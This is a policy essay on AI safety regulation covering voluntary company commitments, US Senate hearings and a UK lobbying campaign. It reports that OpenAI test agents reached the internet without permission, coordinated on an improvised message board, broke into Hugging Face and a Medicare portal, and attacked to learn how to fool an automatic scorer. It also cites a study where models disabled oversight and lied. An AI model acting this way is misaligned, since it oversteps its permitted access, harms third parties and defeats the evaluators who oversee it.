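On paper, the companies had promised to halt if necessary, but each chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. They agreed to seek input from governments only "as appropriate". They could withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of releasing it would outweigh the benefit to society, and could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Several signatories missed the deadline for frameworks, and Elon Musk's xAI met it with a draft.

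In November 2026 a House of Commons committee reported that developers still used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they met them (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It issued a short one, known as a model card, about three weeks later. Google said that spring that it considered the March release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by AISI.

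The Seoul text doesn't settle the dispute. It set a deadline for publishing frameworks but none for reports on individual models, and it didn't specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment. A law could have required the report on the day the public first got access, whatever the company called the release, and a regulator could have fined Google for being late. The public would have had the information about three weeks sooner. Google might still have run the same tests, since a duty to publish results doesn't set a standard for the tests.

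### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

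This is the situation of company A in the earlier example, which does better by racing once it expects B to race. Anthropic may well have been right about its rivals, but competition was always going to be the main pressure on the pledge, and a pledge that no longer binds when rivals are close offers the public little protection. Anthropic did explain the change publicly, as the Seoul text calls for. It is doubtful that a company can follow the new policy and also keep its Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, and no public body has the authority to decide whether it can.

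A law that only required companies to follow their own frameworks would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge, because the company could have rewritten its framework first. A threshold set in law would have stayed in place and would also have bound Anthropic's American competitors. Binding them would have removed much of the company's reason for dropping the pledge, though not its worry about developers in China.

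### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Most dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
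| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
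| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

By the time Hugging Face announced the attack, it had reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July rather than 17 July. He writes that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

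OpenAI's first public account, published on 21 July, made the company look more alert than it had been. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert of 19 July may justify that wording, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and announced it. The August report was franker, acknowledging that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions.

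An outside review also corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that they were looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. To its credit, OpenAI gave the reviewers access voluntarily, but it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

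A duty to report serious incidents within a few days of discovery would have changed little, since OpenAI went public a day after it found the evidence. An earlier warning would have required a duty to report near misses. If OpenAI had reported the alert of 27 June at once, a regulator would have heard about it two weeks before the attack peaked. A regulator with powers over testing could then have ordered OpenAI to stop or to tighten its controls, but only if it took the alert more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. The Commons committee lists the lack of near-miss reporting and weak controls on testing among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

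Officials already had some legal powers to act after the event. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases and found one in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

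Documents released to the Australian parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tips about security flaws. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent, and 92 days after the breach. OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay, and the government was responsible for the last nine days.

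A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned to notify people even with partial information.

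Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. A designated office to receive reports would probably have saved much of the time the government lost. But no reporting deadline could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. That would have required better monitoring, whether voluntary or mandated by law.

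The Australian government moved quickly once the case was public. On 12 October the committee wrote to the Prime Minister recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory safety requirements, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, and for a new regulator to enforce them.

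The committee's final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises, adds that evaluators should have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. It also proposes stopping regulators from using certain compulsory reports to penalise the company that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide what went wrong, but a regulator might struggle to punish a failure it knew about only from such a report. None of these proposals is law yet, and the government plans legislation for 2027.

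### What companies did without a law

OpenAI also took some costly steps that no law required. It deactivated the unreleased model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. In August it paused some training for two weeks and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It paused training again in September after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of an updated Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for past incidents, according to Information Age.

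Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If the companies keep that pledge, the evaluators could learn much more than they would from published reports.

These steps are evidence that competition does not always stop companies from slowing down. But most of them came after an incident had embarrassed the company, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, eight days after its technical report came out. A legal power to halt would have let a regulator examine the new safeguards before training restarted or the model went on sale. The regulator might have reached the same decision as OpenAI, but it would have had no revenue at stake.

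### The White House accord of 2026

The American government had meanwhile returned to voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers for access to advanced models before release. The order asked for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, so outsiders could not tell what companies had agreed to do or whether they were doing it. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

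On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This one is public and a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it created no new legal requirements.

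Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- Technical controls monitor models during training and after release, and keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
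- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, by giving someone outside the company the job of checking. But the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's own board. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so two auditors could approve very different standards of care. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and that the public be able to verify them. Reports to a board committee don't allow the public to do that unless the company publishes them.

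At a 3 December meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will only "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. It is therefore too early to score the accord the way Wang and colleagues scored its predecessor.

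The accord could make another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely if the companies carry it out well, since it calls for controls against that kind of behaviour. It would help less in a case like Medicare's, because none of the four layers requires a company to tell a victim or a government what its agents have done.

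## The US Senate's hearings and closed forums of 2023

Three years before the White House accord, senators heard calls for most of the measures it leaves out, including licences, compulsory testing and recalls. Some of these calls came from the heads of companies that would have had to comply. The Senate held public hearings, invited more than 150 guests to private forums and produced a list of recommendations, but Congress passed no general law on AI.

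### What the witnesses asked for

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, which sells AI to businesses, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor known for challenging the AI industry's claims. On 25 July it questioned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired both hearings, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The Judiciary Committee's transcripts of the two hearings are separate volumes, both titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

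| Witness | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Altman | Licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability, independent audits, and an agency that can take a licence away |
| Montgomery | Rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest, and no new agency |
| Marcus | Access for independent scientists before release, a cabinet-level body in the US and an international one |
| Amodei | Compulsory safety tests before release, money for research on testing, and tighter security for chips and models |
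| Bengio | Licences, independent audits, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable |
| Russell | A licensing agency, an off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and recall of systems that break the rules |

Russell's proposed off switch would have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three years later, but it would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had noticed the attack in time.

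Everyone except Montgomery wanted licences or compulsory tests for powerful models. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He was among at least four senators who supported a federal AI agency in May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn, found general agreement that the government should regulate AI, but no agreement on how or how much (*Oversight of AI*). When the Republican Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether AI needed its own agency, she said she didn't think so.

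There are two reasons to give Altman's support for licences less weight. OpenAI was ahead of most competitors and could more easily afford a licence. In 2025, Altman also told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

### How senators restated the risk

In May, Blumenthal quoted an earlier warning by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", but he didn't mention extinction.

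Blumenthal had misread the warning, and Altman could easily have corrected him but didn't. Two weeks later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The other senators mostly asked about problems they already knew. Hawley worried that companies and campaigns would use AI to manipulate voters. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks if OpenAI trained a model on his songs. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a crowded polling station, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to a made-up address. Nearly everyone brought up social media, which they thought Congress had regulated too late.

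Senators are right to raise these problems, but restating a risk changes the remedy. A government can respond to job losses with retraining and benefits, and to fake election messages with labels. None of these measures requires anyone to inspect a model before its developer finishes training it.

The July hearing dealt with extinction more directly. Blumenthal mentioned it in his opening statement, along with AI that copies itself or resists being turned off. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might supply all the missing steps for a large biological attack. Russell's written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), described an exercise with students at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them.

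Blumenthal's first question to all three witnesses was about the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses Congress's attention better. He later returned to superhuman AI and asked whether a new agency could develop defences against it. He also said that the pause in development some experts wanted wasn't going to happen.

Thirteen senators attended the May hearing, but only five came to the one in July, held on a day when many were flying back to Washington. Crowell & Moring noted in *The Future is Here* (2023) that the July hearing was the committee's fifth on AI that year. Afterwards, Senator Josh Hawley's office published *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which said his questions covered Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

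### Akash Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

Senators and representatives rely on their staff to study a subject and recommend a position. Akash Wasil, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue with hath. He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most of the people he asked in the field had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent person told him not to go.

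Wasil found it easy to get meetings. He sent a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy and was impressed by how many replied. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. Many were desperate to learn about AI but hadn't had time. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Some wanted to know what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China.

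Wasil had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but many found it plausible and some were already worried. They were glad that somebody else was working on it, but had no plans to do so themselves and didn't expect their bosses to either.

About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. That is 6% to 8% of the staffers he met, if he met a different person each time. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. He also got two introductions to members of Congress.

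Many staff asked to see a draft bill, and he didn't have one. He says he should have brought a draft and a one-page summary from the start. He later helped to draft legislation while Larsen was setting up the Center for AI Policy. He had usually mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list of dangers, so some of the staff he briefed may have heard little about it. He says he would emphasise it more if he did the briefings again.

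All of this is Wasil's own impression, and he points out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors. No one can tell what the offices would have done without him. Still, his figures are fairly believable because they are modest, even though he had reason to make the trip sound successful.

### Schumer's closed forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. With another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first took place the day after two more Senate hearings on AI, one with Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist, as Miller (2023) reported in *Transcript*.

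Schumer invited Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates to the first forum, along with union leaders, civil rights campaigners and researchers. About half of the roughly twenty guests were current or former heads of technology companies. They talked for most of a day while senators listened and submitted written questions. Later forums covered narrower subjects, such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security, and drew more academics and campaigners.

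The press and public couldn't attend the forums. Hawley stayed away from the first one and complained that the Senate was taking advice from the biggest technology companies in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that billionaires could lobby senators without facing their questions. Schumer argued that people speak more frankly without cameras, which is probably true. Many guests' written statements are public, but there is no public transcript. People outside the room therefore can't check how senators responded to the warnings they heard, the way they can read how Blumenthal turned a warning about extinction into one about jobs.

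The bluntest of these warnings came from Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He wrote it for the eighth forum, whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks, since AI tends to pass human level quickly once researchers have automated a task at all. Developers don't understand how their models work, because they train them instead of designing them piece by piece, so they couldn't make sure that such an AI would have the same goals as people. He concluded that human extinction was the most likely outcome if they built it before solving this problem.

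The last step is the most disputed. Russell told the Senate that AI more capable than people could pose risks "up to and including human extinction", a much weaker claim than saying extinction is the most likely result. A senator could agree that developers don't understand their models, and want the tests that Amodei proposed, without accepting Bourgon's forecast.

Bourgon asked for an office with the power to license frontier AI, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. As a first step, he wanted companies to be required to test for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new US AI Safety Institute. President Biden had just ordered developers to report their test results, but it was unclear whether they had to run any tests. Bourgon pointed out that requiring companies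 only to report results gives them a reason not to test.

### What Congress produced

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023. It proposed full public supervision. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings such as face recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and people harmed by AI could sue. The two senators didn't turn the framework into a bill before that Congress ended.

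They had already introduced a much narrower bill, to stop AI companies from claiming the legal immunity that protects social media platforms from lawsuits over what users post. In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote, which any one senator can prevent. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected.

Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap". The four senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. On safety, they mostly asked committees to consider questions such as when a powerful model should need testing before release. They didn't propose licences or a new agency. A coalition of civil society groups replied with a critical "shadow report".

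In the House of Representatives, a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published its report, with 89 recommendations, on 17 December 2024. The report favoured gradual steps through existing agencies. The Congress ended 17 days later without enacting a general AI statute.

### Why no law followed

One explanation is that there was no agreed bill. Staff kept asking Wasil for one, the witnesses disagreed about whether to create an agency, and Schumer's group took until May 2024 to publish recommendations that were far from a legal text. But an agreed bill might not have been enough. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn sponsored, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 and never got a vote in the House.

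Concern about extinction also had to compete with concern about jobs, songs and elections. This was probably not the main problem, since Congress didn't pass laws on the concerns that got more attention either. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved three bills on AI and elections, but none became law before the November election. Another committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, which also failed to become law.

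Congress also lacks technical staff. Its Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent employees who wrote studies for committees, until the new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. Since 2019 a team in Congress's audit office has done some similar work, and outsiders provide training. In August 2023, 28 congressional staffers, about one for every 19 members of Congress, attended a three-day workshop at Stanford University, according to Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). Stanford was still running this boot camp in August 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

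Durbin doubted that Congress could respond "quickly and with enough expertise". A shortage of experts makes legislators depend more on companies, and it may have made senators less confident about writing technical rules. But the shortage can't explain much of the failure, because Congress also didn't pass the election bills, which needed little technical knowledge.

The election calendar mattered more. In July 2023 Klobuchar warned that if senators didn't act soon, they could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, so any law needed support from both parties. By July 2024 Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, and a Republican who voted for a similar measure would have been helping the Democrats in an election year.

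Most bills never become law, but that doesn't explain why senators who talked about extinction and said they had to act quickly treated AI like any other subject. Hawley blamed the leaders of both parties, who in his experience talked a lot about Big Tech and never brought serious legislation to a vote. Schumer controlled the Senate's timetable and spent the autumn of 2023, when both parties were unusually open to persuasion, on forums. If he had used those months to draft and debate a licensing bill, it would probably still have failed, because it needed 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in a Republican House. But senators would have had to vote on it or openly refuse to, and voters would have known their positions.

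## ControlAI's one-to-one briefings of British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began meeting parliamentarians in late 2024 and asked each of them to sign a statement. Wasil had held similar meetings with congressional staff in 2023, but he had no draft bill and nothing for an office to sign. ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, used to work at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The group plans to tell every legislator plainly about the risk of extinction and ask each one to take a public stance.

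García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how ControlAI got its meetings. She leads the group's work with parliamentarians, and first looked for those who already took an interest in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to members who had never heard of her, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply, because members get so much mail that an answer can depend on a message being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. Two people from ControlAI usually gave each briefing, which took about 45 minutes. At the end, she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

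The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second welcomes specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

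### What happens in a briefing

García Martínez opens by showing members the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and its list of signatories. She relies on the signatories' authority because, if she said herself that AI might cause human extinction, members would ask how, and she would have to convince them as a stranger from a campaign group. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are pioneers of modern AI, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she says that the list surprised her too, and that she had asked herself what was worrying these people.

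This makes it harder for a member to interpret the warning as being about jobs, as Blumenthal did. But the signatures only show that well-informed people are worried. The sentence they signed doesn't say how likely extinction is or what a government should do about it.

She then uses the slogan "AI is grown, not built" to make Bourgon's point that developers train their models instead of designing them piece by piece. She quotes Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of what goes on in these systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez adds that members were very surprised to hear that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to.

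For evidence of such behaviour, she recommends a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo's researchers gave models a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help achieve it. Some tried to switch off the systems overseeing them, and some lied about what they had done. The situations were artificial, so the paper shows that models can behave like this but not how often they would in ordinary use. Briefers have had a less artificial example since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

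The briefing then compares AI with other dangerous industries and turns to public opinion. García Martínez reports that in ControlAI's polling with YouGov, 79% of people in the UK supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe before release. She gives no sample size or date. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a similar figure of 89% of Britons in favour of an independent regulator with real powers. Questions like these don't mention any downsides and can't show whether anyone would change their vote over AI. García Martínez also brings newspaper articles, which members often ask to keep.

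The briefing ends with something the member can do. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what that was, since they could go home "very aware" and still not know. After that she began to raise it earlier. The main step is signing the statement, but members can also introduce colleagues or sponsor an event in Parliament. She keeps about 80% of the briefing the same each time and uses the rest to try out new arguments, often on members' staff first, because they are franker than members about what they don't understand.

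### The comparison with other industries

Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load before the public drives over it. Drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine, and a regulator must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez sets out the argument in three steps:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk industries.
2. High-risk industries have to meet strict safety standards.
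3. Therefore AI should have to meet strict safety standards.

She says that a critic must argue either that the other industries' standards are excessive or that AI isn't similar enough to those industries. The second step also doesn't hold for every dangerous industry. Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon was an exception, though that example hardly helps a critic of regulation.

The first step is easier to attack. Engineers know roughly what load a bridge will carry, and a drug trial tests one medicine against a particular disease. A general-purpose model has many uses, and nobody has a test that could prove it will stay under control. A supporter can reply that this is a reason for more caution, but the reply works only if the member already finds the danger plausible, because nobody demands proof of safety for software they consider harmless, such as a spreadsheet. The comparison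 therefore depends heavily on the earlier parts of the briefing.

Even if all three steps are right, they support something like the licences that Altman and Russell proposed to the Senate rather than a ban, because a company that meets the standards is allowed to build its bridge. To justify a ban, ControlAI must also claim that no developer can make superintelligence safe. It believes this, but a member could find the bridge comparison convincing and still disagree with that claim.

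### What members knew and how they replied

Between 80 and 85% of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had mostly used ChatGPT now and then for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and a member of a devolved legislature has two to four. Peers often have fewer, and some have none. So few offices have anyone who can spend much time studying AI.

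These impressions come from a campaigner who had reason to find that members needed briefing. *AI safety we are not getting through*, a first post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with no apparent tie to ControlAI, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a meeting with a shadow cabinet minister and says there was very little thinking about superintelligence in Westminster.

Some members told García Martínez that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. This is a good reply to the charge of hype because their willingness to lose money shows that they were sincere, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

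One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. A suggested reply is to ask whether boards always prevent harm. A board also answers to its own company, and a company in a race may gain from taking a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Other members thought that nothing could be done. They asked how governments could manage something this powerful if they couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act beforehand. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that acting early would work. She could add that millions of people post videos, while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, which makes the companies easier to supervise.

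The staff member who said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" had a different doubt. Members and staff who have seen only clumsy chatbots find it hard to imagine AI that could overpower anyone.

### How many members signed

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed 70 or so parliamentarians, and about one in three of them, roughly 24, supported the campaign. In a 2026 evaluation of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and put the conversion rate at about 48.5%.

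The evaluation counts 125 signatories and just over 160 meetings, but some signatories never had a briefing, so dividing the two totals to get 78% overstates how often briefings led to signatures. The 48.5% rate excludes members who signed by email without a meeting, signed in person before the meeting had started, or already supported the cause. If that rate applies to all 160 meetings, briefings produced about 78 signatures and other routes about 47. The number from briefings may be lower, because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. García Martínez had given 126 first briefings directly to parliamentarians by February 2026, and 48.5% of those is 61.

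Emails from constituents account for few of the other signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which by the evaluation's estimate brought in five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two briefings per signature.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two implies that later briefings went much better. If 24 of the first 70 members signed and 78 of all 160 did, then 54 of the last 90 signed, or 60%. García Martínez says that meetings became easier to get after 40 to 50 members had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and members saw people they trusted taking part. ControlAI had also improved its briefing. But some members from the early meetings may have signed months later, and the 2025 figure may be based on different exclusions, so the real improvement could be smaller.

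Signatures came more slowly after December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that the total passed 100 in the second week of December. It had been roughly 24 in mid-May, so the campaign had gained about 11 names a month. Over the next five months it gained about 5 a month, and in August 2026 the front page of ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the total as over 125. The most willing members may already have signed. ControlAI may also have been collecting fewer signatures for the old statement because it was putting more effort into a ban.

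### How fast the campaign was

The evaluation calls the campaign "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" in recent British political history and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and whose founders and members include some ControlAI staff. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft. They disclose all this and invited criticism. Readers can also check much of what they claim using their table of campaigns.

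The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, three of which are especially useful comparisons. Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the EU. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The rates below are calculated from the evaluation's figures. The last column assumes that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, since the evaluation describes the split between MPs and Lords as almost equal.

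| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Signatories per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI recruited signatories twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but it recruited MPs no faster. The People's Pledge recruited MPs two and a half times as fast as ControlAI. The Big Ask was probably faster than the table shows, because its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that lapses at the end of a session. If they all signed in the 18 months before the government announced a climate bill, the rate was about 23 MPs a month.

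The monthly rate also depends on the starting date. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing members and asking for their support in September 2024. Counting from September gives 20 months and 6.3 signatories a month. Comparing a new campaign with Zero Hour's average over five and a half years also favours the new one, since campaigns tend to recruit their most willing supporters first. A fairer comparison would use Zero Hour's first 16 months, which the table doesn't show separately.

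The claim about efficiency is less well supported. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and gained 31 signatories per person per year. Zero Hour had one or two and gained about 45 signatories a year, or between 22 and 45 per person. These figures exclude Zero Hour's volunteers.

According to the evaluation, ControlAI started without advantages such as insiders, well-known early supporters or existing public sentiment. It did start with no contacts in Parliament, and building a cross-party group in 16 months is a real achievement. But it could show members a list that included Hinton, Altman and Bill Gates, and its own polling found that large majorities supported regulation.

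The evaluation's claim that ControlAI has signed up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians looks wrong, because it implies that there are only about 1,400 of them. The Commons has 650 members, the Lords roughly 800, the Scottish Parliament 129 and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90, and the Welsh Senedd had 60 until its election in May 2026. That makes about 1,730, so the share is about 7%. The evaluation's total is close to that of the Commons and Lords alone, so it may have included the 32 devolved signatories but left the devolved legislatures out of the total.

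### Who agreed to meet and what they signed

Members who think extinction from AI is absurd can ignore the emails, so those who accept a briefing are probably more open to persuasion than their colleagues. By February 2026 García Martínez had briefed about 7% of all parliamentarians. The other 93% would not necessarily sign half the time, as those briefed did.

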